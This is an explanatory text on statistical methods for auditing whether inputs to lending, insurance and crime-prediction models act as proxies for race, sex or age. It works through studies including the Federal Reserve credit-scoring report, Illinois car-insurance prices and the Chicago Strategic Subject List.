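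These scores look low partly because of the scale. Weerts and colleagues describe mutual information as running from 0 to 1, but their published counts give 0.271 only with natural logarithms. On that scale, no feature in this dataset could score more than about 0.64 for sex or 0.55 for race. The relationship feature therefore removes about 43% of the uncertainty about a person's sex, and native country removes roughly 17% of the uncertainty about race.

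The 43% figure is an average, and some values predict sex almost perfectly. Of the 19,716 people recorded as "Husband", all but one were male, and of the 2,331 recorded as "Wife", all but three were female. Other values, such as "Not-in-family", lower the average because they apply to similar numbers of men and women.

Sharma tested the values separately, with B at 19, and flagged 16. Three revealed sex: "Husband", "Wife" and work in private households. The other 13, all countries or regions of birth, revealed race. Sharma also reports the strength of evidence for each value, so readers can recount at other levels of B.

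| Group | Share of records | T at B = 19 | Flags at B = 19 | Flags at B = 50 | Flags at B = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 66.8% | 0.975 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Female | 33.2% | 0.904 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| White | 85.5% | 0.991 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 9.6% | 0.668 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Asian-Pacific Islander | 3.1% | 0.379 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| American Indian | 1.0% | 0.156 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 0.8% | 0.137 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

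The count for race falls from 13 to 10 to 6 as B rises. All the flags come from the native country column, so an auditor who counts columns would report one at every level.

A value can be flagged for a group even when most people with that value are outside the group. The test flags the Dominican Republic for the group "Other", although only about 20% of the 103 people born there were in it, because the group is so small that 20% is far above its base rate. A lender that marked down applicants born there would mostly affect people outside that group.

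Correlation would produce a different list. Only one of the 13 race flags, birth in the Philippines, has a correlation above 0.3 in magnitude. Birth in the United States has a negative correlation of magnitude 0.36 with the Asian-Pacific Islander group, since only 1% of US-born people in the data belong to it. The regional test does not flag this feature because the test flags only values where a group is concentrated.

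Weerts and colleagues argue that European law requires not only a strong statistical link but also a plausible reason why the person would have been classified differently but for the protected attribute. "Husband" and "Wife" meet this condition by definition. Country of birth probably doesn't, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that it cannot by itself establish someone's ethnic origin. Yet the strength of evidence is similar in the two cases, at 667 for "Wife" and 519 for birth in China. US credit law protects national origin separately, so an American lender would have reason to exclude country of birth whatever its link to race.

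### Region size, B and imputed race

Sharma leaves the auditor several choices that can each change the count, including the size of the regions. If a single region holds all the records, a group's share equals its base rate, and if each region holds one record, the highest share is always 100%. Large regions can hide a pocket where one group is concentrated. Suppose a narrow band of incomes contains 5% of the records, and 95% of those records belong to a group with a base rate of 20%. With twenty regions, one could match the band and show 95%. With ten, the band shares a region with an equal number of ordinary records, and the share drops to about 56%, well below the cutoff of 82.6%. A pocket that straddles the boundary between two regions can also go unnoticed. Overlapping regions would fix that, but they require far more tests.

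Small regions produce flags by chance. If 20% of people belong to the group and an auditor uses an unrelated feature to split 10,000 records into regions of five, at least one region will consist entirely of group members almost half the time. Using the lower end of the margin of error helps a great deal, because for five members out of five it is about 0.69, too low for a flag. In the census data, Sharma also required at least 30 records per value. This excluded Laos (23 records) and Cambodia (28), which would have raised the number of race flags from 13 to 15. A minimum of 31 would also have excluded Hong Kong and Thailand, which have 30 records each, and lowered the number to 11.

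Neither the law nor the mathematics determines the cutoff B. Sharma treats 19 as an illustration and uses 3, a conventional level for evidence worth reporting, in another experiment. One suggestion is to measure the strength of features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, and use the results as reference points for setting B. This would keep B consistent with current practice, but if reviewers have been too lenient, the cutoff will be too lenient as well. Lenders could also set two levels of B to sort features into low, medium and high risk.

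The test does not measure whether a feature predicts repayment. Sharma sees this as an advantage because the result doesn't depend on a particular outcome and the auditor doesn't need outcome data. An earlier article by the company Upstart, *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*, defines a proxy as a variable that stops predicting creditworthiness among members of one protected group alone. A credit score could be a proxy under Sharma's test but not under Upstart's definition.

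Imputed race calls for a further correction, because it can make a region that truly reaches T appear to fall short. Sharma's remedy is to lower the cutoff to

T′ = Tμ₁ + (1 − T)μ₀,

where μ₁ is the average probability of membership that the estimator gives to true members and μ₀ is the average it gives to everyone else. Suppose a group makes up 3% of applicants and its members get an average probability of 0.6. If the estimates are right on average, non-members get about 0.012. With B at 19, the cutoff then falls from 37% to about 23%, and an auditor who skipped the correction would miss every feature whose highest measured share lay between the two.

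The auditor needs a sample with known race to measure μ₁ and μ₀. The formula works only if the estimator's errors are unrelated to the feature, so it fails for ZIP code when the estimator uses addresses.

### Adjusting a flagged feature

Lenders usually remove a feature that they regard as a proxy, but Sharma proposes adjusting it instead. A separate model uses each person's other features to calculate a correction and adds it to the flagged feature. The model is trained to lower the highest regional share while keeping the corrections small. It needs group labels only during training.

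Sharma tried this on California census data, where the test with B at 3 flagged education as revealing membership of the group "some other race". The group makes up about 12% of the records but at least 29% of people without a high-school diploma. Removing education reduced an income-prediction model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the adjustment lowered the highest share from 0.29 to 0.16 and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that removing education would have lost.

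But the correction depends only on features that the income model also receives, so a flexible enough model could learn to subtract it and recover the original education level. The inputs together contain exactly as much information about race as before, even though the audit count has fallen by one. Sharma does not claim that an adjusted feature would comply with discrimination law.

### Several weak features together

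Sharma acknowledges that several features can each fall below T but together reveal race. If the features are independent within each group, their strengths multiply. Suppose a group makes up 3% of applicants and three features each have a strength of 3, below the required 19. For someone who falls in the revealing region of all three, the combined strength is 27, and their probability of belonging to the group rises from 3% to about 46%. That is above the 37% cutoff for a single feature, but the audit count is still zero.

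*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposes a way to test all the features at once. The auditor trains a model to predict the protected attribute from everything else and calculates its balanced error rate, which is the average of its error rates for group members and for other people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 0. Averaging the two rates prevents a model from looking accurate just because it assigns everyone to the majority.

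The balanced error rate is directly connected to outcomes. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a selection process has a disparate impact if a group's success rate is 80% or less of the rate for others. Suppose a lender is exactly at that threshold, approving 40% of a group and 50% of everyone else. Someone who guessed that all rejected applicants belong to the group and all approved applicants don't would be wrong for 40% of members and 50% of non-members, a balanced error rate of 0.45. In general, if a lender at the 80% threshold approves a fraction β of the group, the balanced error rate of this guess is 1/2 − β/8.

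Therefore, if no model can predict group membership from the features with an error rate of 0.45 or lower, a lender that relies on those features and approves 40% of the group cannot fail the 80% test. The guarantee weakens as approvals become rarer. At an approval rate of 4%, the error rate would have to stay above 0.495, which is almost the same as guessing. Successful prediction shows that some rule based on the features could produce a large gap, but it does not show that the lender's model does.

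The result also depends on which model makes the predictions, because a simple model may miss patterns that a lender's more complex model can use. Weerts and colleagues recommend testing with the same type of model that makes the decisions.

Ordinary mortgage data can reveal protected attributes quite accurately. In *Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) removed a protected attribute from a Boston Federal Reserve dataset and predicted it from the remaining variables. The AUC was 0.84 for whether applicants were older than the area's median age and 0.90 for marital status. Gillis did not run this test for race.

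The problem also arises with text. California requires prosecutors to make some charging decisions from case narratives with race-related information removed. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) warns that prosecutors may still infer race with reasonable confidence from what remains, including the type of crime and quotations in African-American Vernacular English. Removing all such cues could deprive prosecutors of facts they need.

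Upstart's own lending model has undergone both kinds of test. After two advocacy groups raised concerns in 2020 about its use of education data, the company agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), no input reached the firm's cutoff for sex, 0.3 on a single-feature measure called Information Value. At a strength of 40, Sharma's rare value would score only about 0.17 on this measure, so this cutoff would not flag it. The firm also tried to predict sex from all the inputs together. The F1 score, which is higher when a model finds more group members and mislabels fewer others, rose from 0.649 without the inputs to 0.748 with them, an increase the firm considered too small to matter.

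Some inputs did exceed the cutoff for predicting whether borrowers were 62 or older, and using all of them raised the F1 score from 0.062 to 0.557. Relman Colfax had found earlier that no single input was a meaningful predictor of race, but it cautioned that a machine-learning model can combine inputs internally in ways that the firm's tests would not detect. In its 2021 report, the firm also noted that neither agencies nor courts had clearly defined what makes a variable a "close proxy".

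The monitoring ended in March 2024. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024), Relman Colfax found no evidence that any variable acted as a close proxy for a protected group, but did find disparities in approvals for Black applicants.

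## Credit scores and car insurance: does the input stand in for race?

An auditor who flags every detectable correlation with race will flag almost every input. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, studied the algorithms that help courts decide whether to detain defendants before trial and found that nearly all of the inputs correlate with race. Many lawyers and policymakers advise leaving out race and everything correlated with it, which would leave such an algorithm with almost no inputs.

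Yang and Dobbie keep the inputs and change how the algorithm weighs them. One method includes race when estimating the weights, then enters the same race value for everyone when making predictions. The other estimates the weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. With either method, a criminal record counts only as far as it predicts outcomes among people of the same race. In New York City data, both would have led to substantially fewer Black defendants being detained than under commonly used algorithms.

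An auditor can use the same idea to test a single input by fitting the model without race, then with race, and checking whether the input's weight changes.

### Fitting the model with and without race

Fagan illustrates the test with a made-up case about divorce. A bank may not refuse loans because of marital status, but it can see whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint accounts they hold. Suppose these two inputs each explain half the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it explains all the variation and the predictive power of the other two inputs drops to zero, because they predicted default only by revealing who was divorced.

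A correlation between credit scores and race doesn't show whether an insurer is using the scores as a stand-in for race. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz compares two sentences, "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first describes an association, while the second describes a model using zip code in place of race. The result of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, for example, is associated with race, perhaps strongly enough to exceed any cutoff an auditor might choose. But doctors use the test to predict sickle-cell anemia, which the variant causes, and Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race.

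For a linear model, the auditor fits two equations to the same records:

outcome = a + φW + other inputs

outcome = a′ + φ′W + κA + other inputs

W is the input suspected of standing in for race, and A is the group label, coded 1 or 0. The coefficient on W is φ when the model leaves out race and φ′ when it includes race. κ is the difference between the groups that remains after the model accounts for the inputs. The shift is φ − φ′, which auditors often express as a percentage of φ.

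The algebra of linear regression gives the shift exactly:

φ − φ′ = κδ

Here δ is the coefficient on W when the auditor uses W and the other inputs to predict A. An input's coefficient therefore shifts only if the input is linked to race and race helps predict the outcome. An audit count measures only the link to race and does not use the outcome.

The figures below are invented. The lender considers each input on its own, all quantities are in standard deviations, and group membership correlates with default at 0.20.

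| Input | Correlation with race | Coefficient without race | Coefficient with race | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid phone plan | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Missed payments | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 7% |
| Type of email address | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 100% |

An audit with a cutoff of 0.2 counts the phone plan and missed payments, which have the same correlation with race. The coefficient-shift test does not flag missed payments, but it does flag the email address, which the audit leaves out. However, the lender would need a great many records to measure the email address's small coefficient reliably.

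The test works only if race predicts the outcome better than the suspected input does. Fagan's example, taken literally, fails this condition. If name changes and joint accounts together explain every difference in default, and marital status does too, then marital status is an exact combination of the other two, and a regression can't attribute the differences to marital status rather than to them.

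Tschantz considers two equally good inputs. Ridge regression, which spreads weight over similar inputs, gives each a weight of 1 if it is used alone and 0.5 if both are used. Whichever input the auditor starts with therefore loses half its weight when the other is added, so it looks like a proxy for the other. Lasso regression, which tends to drop inputs, may give either one a weight of zero. The auditor then needs outside knowledge to decide which input is standing in for the other.

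### The Federal Reserve's study of credit scores

In 2003 Congress asked the Federal Reserve to find out whether credit scoring harms the groups that credit law protects. Scoring companies keep their models secret, and lenders generally may not record race, so the Federal Reserve's staff had to assemble the data and build a model themselves. Their results are in the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007).

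The staff obtained the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people, as of June 2003 and December 2004, from the credit bureau TransUnion. They avoided most of the problems with imputing race by matching these records to Social Security files, which record the race people gave when applying for a card. TransUnion also supplied 312 "credit characteristics" for each person, such as the number of accounts or the months since the last missed payment.

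An automatic procedure modeled on industry practice chose 19 of the 312 features. The model sorts people into three groups by credit record (thin, clean or seriously delinquent) and scores each group with its own formula. It predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on an account and reports the score as a percentile from 0 to 100.

None of the 19 characteristics had a correlation with race above 0.1, so the audit count at that cutoff is zero. Most of the correlations were far below 0.1. The main analysis covered 232,467 people, enough to detect correlations far below the cutoff. Yang and Dobbie studied a different field and were concerned with any correlation at all, so this result doesn't contradict their work.

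Black people scored 28.3 points lower on average than non-Hispanic whites. If one in ten people in that comparison was Black, the score's correlation with race was about 0.29. An audit that treats the score as a single input would flag it at a cutoff of 0.2, but an audit of the score's 19 characteristics would flag none of them, even at 0.1. More than half of the gap arose because Black people more often had thin or seriously delinquent records, which the model scores lower on average. The rule that sorts people into record types is not one of the 19 characteristics, so counting characteristics misses it.

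To test whether the characteristics stood in for race, the staff re-estimated their weights in two ways. First, they used data only from non-Hispanic whites. Second, they used data from everyone and included race in the model when estimating the weights, but ignored it when calculating scores. Yang and Dobbie later proposed the same two methods for courts.

With either version, the average score of Black people rose by only 0.1 point. About 2% of all people saw their score change by 5 points or more, and the model predicted default about as well as before. The Federal Reserve also compared the weights directly and found only minor differences. This check was necessary because percentile scores stay the same when every weight shrinks by the same proportion.

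The result means more because Black borrowers fell behind more often than other borrowers with the same score. Race therefore added some information about default beyond the score, so κ was not zero, and an input that stood in for race could have shifted.

Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2012), in *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?*, extended the analysis by repeating the choice of characteristics as well as the estimation of weights, in case the original model had omitted a characteristic whose link to race masked its predictive value. They found no such characteristic. Two new ones entered the race-neutral models, but both closely resembled characteristics that had dropped out. In the title, "disparate impact" refers to a statistical finding that an input works at least partly as a proxy. The Federal Reserve calls this a "differential effect" to distinguish it from the legal term.

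### The result for age

The same method did find a proxy for age. When the staff added age to the model, the average score rose by 1.5 points for people aged 62 or older and fell by 0.4 points for people under 30. The staff traced most of the change to one characteristic, the average age of a person's accounts.

The coefficients for account age moved in the opposite direction from those in Fagan's example, so an auditor who looked only for shrinking coefficients would have missed this proxy. Avery and colleagues compared the weights for the most common account age among people 30 or younger and the most common among people 62 or older. The difference was 0.72 in the original model and about 0.97 in the age-neutral ones. Long-standing accounts distinguish good risks from bad ones better among people of the same age than among people of different ages, so leaving out age had reduced their estimated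 effect.

Older people had lower scores than they would have had in an age-neutral model. The characteristic predicted default even among people of the same age, so dropping it was not an attractive remedy. The Federal Reserve suggested keeping it and using the weights from the age-neutral model, which would remove the age effect and lose less accuracy than dropping it would.

### Objections to the credit study

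One weakness is the choice of comparison group, which the Federal Reserve acknowledges may affect the conclusions. It says it chose non-Hispanic whites because no other group in the sample was large enough. The white-only model measures how well a characteristic predicts default among white borrowers, so it can't show whether the same characteristic predicts default differently among Black borrowers. The model that includes all groups assumes that belonging to a group changes every member's score by the same amount.

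The main analysis also left out about 69,000 of the 301,536 people because they lacked one or both of two commercial credit scores. People often lack a score because they have too few active accounts, so the study provides less evidence about people who make little use of credit.

Rice and Swesnik (2014) make a different objection, which better data would not resolve. They argue that many scoring factors reflect the riskiness of the borrower's surroundings and loan products as well as the borrower's own. They trace this to a long history of housing discrimination, including federal "residential security maps" in the 1930s that rated communities of color as high risk and helped exclude them from cheap mainstream loans.

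Suppose a company sells expensive loans mainly in Black neighborhoods, and the cost itself pushes borrowers into default. Having an account with that company will then predict default among its white customers too, so the account will have about the same weight in a model fitted only to white people and will pass the coefficient-shift test. The account isn't a stand-in for race, as the test result indicates, but people still get lower scores for having been offered worse loans.

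The Federal Reserve looked closely at loans from finance companies because critics had raised concerns about them. The model included one characteristic based on these loans, the number of open personal finance installment accounts. Its weight was virtually the same in the original model and both race-neutral ones. One would expect this result if the accounts reveal something about the borrower, but also if Rice and Swesnik are right about the loans.

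### Car insurance prices in Illinois

The Federal Trade Commission used the with-and-without-race comparison on credit-based insurance scores in 2007, and Colorado's insurance regulator included it in a 2023 draft rule for life insurers. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied the comparison to Illinois car insurance prices collected by the news organization ProPublica.

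The data contain quotes from 34 companies in each of 923 ZIP codes, or 31,382 prices. Every quote is for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. Only her ZIP code varies. In 104 of the ZIP codes, at least half of the residents are not white. The average annual premium in those ZIP codes was $482, about 35% higher than the $356 average elsewhere. Insurance losses per vehicle were only about 12% higher there, according to the state's figures.

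Huang and Hooker tested whether this loss figure, which they call state risk, is a proxy for race. For each company, they fitted a model that predicts log price from log state risk and whether the ZIP code is in Chicago. They then added a label for majority-minority ZIP codes and measured how much the coefficient on state risk changed.

They flagged a company if the result passed two cutoffs. To rule out chance, they divided the shift by its standard error and required the result, z, to exceed 1.645 in size. To rule out trivial changes, they required the shift to exceed 10% of the original coefficient. Sixteen of the 34 companies passed both, with shifts from 10.2% to 22.2%. (Two passages in the paper give the total as 17, but the company-by-company results support 16.)

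### How the formula and the 10% cutoff change the total

Analysts usually calculate the standard error as if the two coefficients came from separate samples:

SE² = Var(φ) + Var(φ′)

Under this formula no company reaches a z of 1.645, and the total is zero. But both coefficients come from the same prices in the same ZIP codes. If the sample happens to push one of them up, it almost certainly pushes up the other, so the difference between them is much steadier than either coefficient alone. The correct formula takes this into account:

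SE² = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2Cov(φ, φ′)

The correction makes the standard error 92% smaller on average, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.99 between the two estimates. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, z rises from 1.34 to 15.73. The lowest z of any company is now 4.00, so all 34 pass the test for chance. They would still pass with a Bonferroni correction for 34 tests, which would raise the cutoff to about 3.

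With the corrected formula, then, the z cutoff no longer separates the companies, and the total depends on the minimum shift.

| Minimum relative shift | Flagged, usual formula | Flagged, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 34 |
| 9% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 0 | 16 |
| 11% | 0 | 11 |
| 12% | 0 | 6 |
| 15% | 0 | 3 |

Raising the minimum from 9% to 11% halves the total. Huang and Hooker describe the 10% cutoff as their own judgment and recommend that auditors set it in advance. Colorado's draft rule treated any shift in a coefficient, however small, as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. By that standard, all 34 companies would be suspect.

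Expressing the shift as a percentage also affects which companies the audit flags. The dollar figures below are the extra annual premium in majority-minority ZIP codes after adjusting for state risk and Chicago.

| Company | Extra premium | Relative shift | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property and Casualty | $158 | 12.5% | Yes |
| Metropolitan Group | $120 | 9.3% | No |
| State Farm Mutual | $92 | 7.4% | No |
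| USAA Casualty | $35 | 11.5% | Yes |

USAA Casualty has one of the smallest price gaps in the data and is flagged, while Metropolitan Group has a gap more than three times as large and is not. The reason follows from the formula φ − φ′ = κδ. All the companies quoted prices for the same ZIP codes, so δ, the link between state risk and the minority label, is the same for each (about 0.092, judging by the published results). The shift, φ − φ′, is therefore each company's price gap in logarithms, κ, multiplied by a constant. The relative shift is this shift divided by the coefficient on state risk. That coefficient is very small for USAA Casualty, so even a small price gap produces a large relative shift. When the risk figure is 10% higher, USAA Casualty's premium is about 0.7% higher, compared with 2.7% at Metropolitan Group.

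Fagan also proposes a different kind of limit, on the model as a whole. Each model would have a total proxy power, the extent to which its inputs substitute for a protected attribute. If two models predict equally well, the one with less proxy power is fairer. In the divorce example, a bank would have to drop the name changes and joint accounts if military service predicted default just as well and had no link to marital status.

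When dropping proxies slightly reduces accuracy, Fagan suggests that lawmakers cap total proxy power and adjust the cap as courts and developers learn more. Capping the total would make it harder to evade the rule by splitting one strong proxy into several weak ones. Lawmakers would still have to choose a number, as Huang and Hooker did.

### What the Illinois total leaves out

The 16 is a count of companies, whereas an audit counts the flagged inputs to a single model. Huang and Hooker tested one input, state risk, 34 times. An ordinary audit would give the same result for state risk at every company, because its correlation with the minority label depends on the ZIP codes and not on the companies' prices. The published averages imply a correlation of about 0.11, so an audit would flag state risk at a cutoff of 0.1 but not at 0.2.

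The companies aren't independent of one another either. Geico accounts for three of the 16 flags, and Country, Metropolitan, Travelers and USAA account for two each, so counting brands instead of companies would give about ten.

State risk may not be an input to the insurers' models. This statewide measure combines the losses of all insurers from 2012 to 2014, while the prices date from 2017. When ProPublica first published its analysis, the industry objected that the measure is a poor substitute for each company's own estimate of risk. Huang and Hooker had no other rating variable to test, and they present the data as an illustration of their method, not as proof that any insurer intended to discriminate.

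Using price as the outcome creates another difficulty. In the credit study, race could improve the prediction of default because default depends on many things that a credit record doesn't contain, but an insurance price depends only on what the company enters into its formula. Assuming that no insurer enters a ZIP code's racial makeup, the minority label can improve predictions of price only by standing in for rating factors that the audit leaves out or for nonlinear relationships that its linear model doesn't fit.

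Suppose an insurer charges for state risk and also for local car theft, and theft is more common in the majority-minority ZIP codes. An audit without theft data will find that the minority label predicts higher prices. The coefficient on state risk will shift when the auditor adds the label, so the auditor may flag state risk even though the price difference comes from the charge for theft. The auditor would still need the theft data to judge whether that charge is fair.

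An insurer can also pass the test even if its prices differ widely by race. Huang and Hooker separately tested the price gap. A company passed only if the data showed that its gap was within 5% of the average premium, or $18.51 a year, and that the ratio between the two prices was no more extreme than 0.80. None of the 34 companies passed. The 18 companies not flagged for a proxy charged between $34 and $120 a year more in majority-minority ZIP codes than in other ZIP codes with the same state risk.

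## Crime-prediction models: adding a cutoff for influence

An ordinary audit count can flag an input that barely affects the model's output, because it is calculated without using the output. Huang and Hooker's coefficient-shift test also flagged USAA Casualty, even though its prices barely depended on the risk figure. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) therefore calls part of a model a proxy only if it is both associated with the protected attribute and influential on the output, with a separate cutoff for each. A part can meet this definition even if it has other predictive value.

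Their original version covered models that sort people into classes. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson adapted it to linear regression in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* and tested it on two crime datasets.

### Association and influence

A linear regression model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results:

Ŷ = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

Yeom and colleagues define a component as any part of this sum, including fractions of its terms:

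P = w₁b₁X₁ + w₂b₂X₂ + … + wₙbₙXₙ, with each weight w between 0 and 1.

For a protected attribute Z, the two measures are

association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z))

influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and Cov is the covariance. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, r, so association is r squared. A cutoff of 0.04 for association is therefore the same as a cutoff of 0.2 for |r|.

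The influence formula is based on how far the model's output would move if a component's value for one person were replaced with its value for another person chosen at random. The average squared change is 2 × Var(P). Dividing this by the same quantity for the whole model gives the formula, so the whole model has an influence of 1. A component's influence can exceed 1 if the rest of the model cancels much of its variation.

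The search covers combinations of terms because a model can add its terms in any order. In the model b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃, b₁X₁ + b₃X₃ is as much a part of the calculation as b₁X₁ + b₂X₂. Yeom and colleagues also include fractions of terms because b₁X₁ plus half of b₃X₃ may correlate more strongly with race than b₁X₁ alone or b₁X₁ + b₃X₃.

Testing a model's components can also reveal bias that comparing average scores would miss. Suppose a police department has a racially biased risk model and lowers the scores of some Black people until the two groups' averages match. The Black people whose scores were not lowered are no better off, and the biased model is still a component of the adjusted one.

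### A two-input example

In an invented example, a risk score has two uncorrelated inputs. The local arrest rate has a correlation of 0.60 with race but produces only 4% of the variation in the score. Past offenses have a correlation of 0.10 with race and produce the other 96%. An ordinary audit with a correlation cutoff of 0.2 would count the arrest rate but not past offenses.

| Component | Association | Influence |
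|---|---|---|
| Local arrest rate | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Past offenses | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Arrest rate plus a quarter of past offenses | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Arrest rate plus half of past offenses | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Whole score | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The next table shows what the test flags at different pairs of cutoffs.

| Association cutoff | Influence cutoff | Arrest rate alone | Past offenses alone | Some combination |
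|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | No | No | No |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | No | Yes | Yes |

With the influence cutoff raised from 0.03 to 0.05, the arrest rate is no longer flagged, but the model still contains a proxy. Adding a quarter of past offenses to the arrest rate gives a component with an influence of 0.10 and an association with race that is still above 0.20. However, past offenses are only weakly linked to race and account for 0.06 of that influence, so an auditor should check what a flagged component contains before drawing conclusions from it.

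### Searching the combinations

Since the weights can take any value between 0 and 1, no one can test every component. Yeom and colleagues use an optimization program to find the most influential component whose association reaches the association cutoff. If that component falls below the influence cutoff, the model contains no proxy. They run the search twice, once for positive and once for negative correlations with the protected attribute.

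An arrow represents each quantity, and its length is the quantity's standard deviation. The smaller the angle between two arrows, the more positive the correlation between their quantities. Components that reach the association cutoff lie inside a cone around the arrow for race, or inside the opposite cone if the correlation is negative. The exact version of the search looks for the longest arrow that the model's terms can form within the cone. This is hard for standard methods because they can stop at an arrow that is longer than its neighbors but not the longest in the cone.

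The approximate version replaces the length of the combined arrow with the sum of the lengths of its parts. This makes the problem easy to solve, and the algorithms ran in under a second on both crime datasets. The combined arrow is never longer than that sum, so the approximation can overstate influence but never understate it. A result below the cutoff therefore proves there is no proxy, while a result above it may be a false alarm. In the two-input example, with both cutoffs at 0.20, the approximate search gives an influence of 0.21, but no component with enough association has a true influence above 0.11.

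### The Chicago risk list

The Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the version with published data used eight inputs:

- age at latest arrest
- shootings in which the person was a victim
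- aggravated batteries or assaults in which the person was a victim
- arrests for violent offenses
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- narcotics arrests
- gang affiliation
- the trend in the person's involvement in crime.

Yeom and colleagues had the scores but not the model, so they fitted a linear regression that predicts the score from the same eight inputs. It explained about 80% of the variation in the scores. They tested for race proxies among 290,085 people recorded as Black or white. The table shows the most influential component they found at each association cutoff, along with the approximate search's estimate, which is an upper limit.

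| Association cutoff | Same cutoff as a correlation | Largest influence found | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.043 | 0.143 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 0.07 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

With an influence cutoff of 0.05, the model contains a proxy for race at association cutoffs up to 0.03 and definitely contains none at 0.05. The result at 0.04 is uncertain because the exact search stopped early, so a component with an influence between 0.043 and 0.143 could exist. Raising the influence cutoff to 0.20 would leave proxies only at association cutoffs of 0.01 and 0.02.

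Yeom and colleagues found weaker proxies for gender than for race, and they conclude that the model shows no sign of significant discrimination. That conclusion depends on treating a correlation of 0.17 as too weak to matter, and it covers only people already on the list. The department scored everyone arrested within a four-year period, and the Inspector General notes that the list's demographics mirrored those of arrests in Chicago. If police arrested Black residents too readily, that bias affected who received a score, and no test of the model's components can detect it.

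A peer reviewer of *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* objected that the paper gave no guidance on choosing the association cutoff. The published version advises against setting either cutoff much above 0.05 and suggests comparing the influence cutoff with the influence of individual inputs.

The same reviewer pointed out that nobody knows the right answer for real data, so the experiments could not show whether the method works. In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) avoided this problem by deliberately building a biased model. A standard regression on the Chicago data relies mainly on age, so they used only age and narcotics arrests, and gave the arrests about half as much weight as age. They then matched Black people to similar white people. Of the 3,683 Black people whom the model labeled high risk, 1,290 had a white match labeled low risk. Of the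 37,877 Black people labeled low risk, only four had a white match labeled high risk.

The two-cutoff test might have missed this bias. Narcotics arrests have a correlation of 0.12 with race, which is an association of only 0.014. Their influence in the biased model would be about 0.18 if they were unrelated to age. They would pass an influence cutoff of 0.05 but fall far short of an association cutoff of 0.05. The test would flag the model only if some combination of narcotics arrests and age had a much stronger link to race. A feature with a weak link to race can evidently change many decisions if the model relies on it heavily and many people's scores are close to the threshold.

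### Communities and Crime

The second dataset describes 1,994 US communities, using figures from the 1990 census and 1995 FBI crime reports. Yeom and colleagues removed variables that directly measure race or have missing values, which left 90 inputs. They fitted a linear model to predict each community's violent crime rate. The protected attribute was each community's percentage of Black residents minus its percentage of white residents, rather than the race of any individual.

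Here the choice of cutoffs hardly matters. One combination of 58 inputs has an influence of 0.34 at an association cutoff of 0.85 (a correlation of about 0.92). The strongest single input has an association of 0.73 (a correlation of about 0.85). An ordinary audit with a correlation cutoff of 0.9 would therefore count no inputs, even though the combination exceeds that cutoff.

Another component has an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so it varies 14.5 times as much as the model's predictions. Other inputs cancel most of that variation. Large terms that offset each other are common when inputs overlap this much, and their sizes can change when the model is refitted. An influence of 14.5 is therefore weaker evidence of heavy reliance on race than it may seem.

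Yeom and colleagues also conclude that the model amplifies bias, because its predictions have an association of 0.65 with racial makeup, compared with 0.48 for actual crime rates. But predictions contain less random variation than actual crime rates, and that alone raises the association. If the model explained 74% of the variation in crime and its errors were unrelated to racial makeup, the association would rise from 0.48 to 0.65 even if the model did not exaggerate the difference between communities.

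### Exempting a justified input

A disparate impact can be lawful if it is justified, so Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one input, for instance because it directly causes the outcome. They suggest that a crime-prediction model might be allowed to use prior convictions even if one group has more of them.

A proxy is exempt if it passes two checks. The auditor first removes the exempt input from the component and tests whether the rest is still a proxy. If it is, the exempt input can't be the explanation, and the component stays flagged. The auditor then checks that the component's association with race exceeds that of the exempt input alone by no more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

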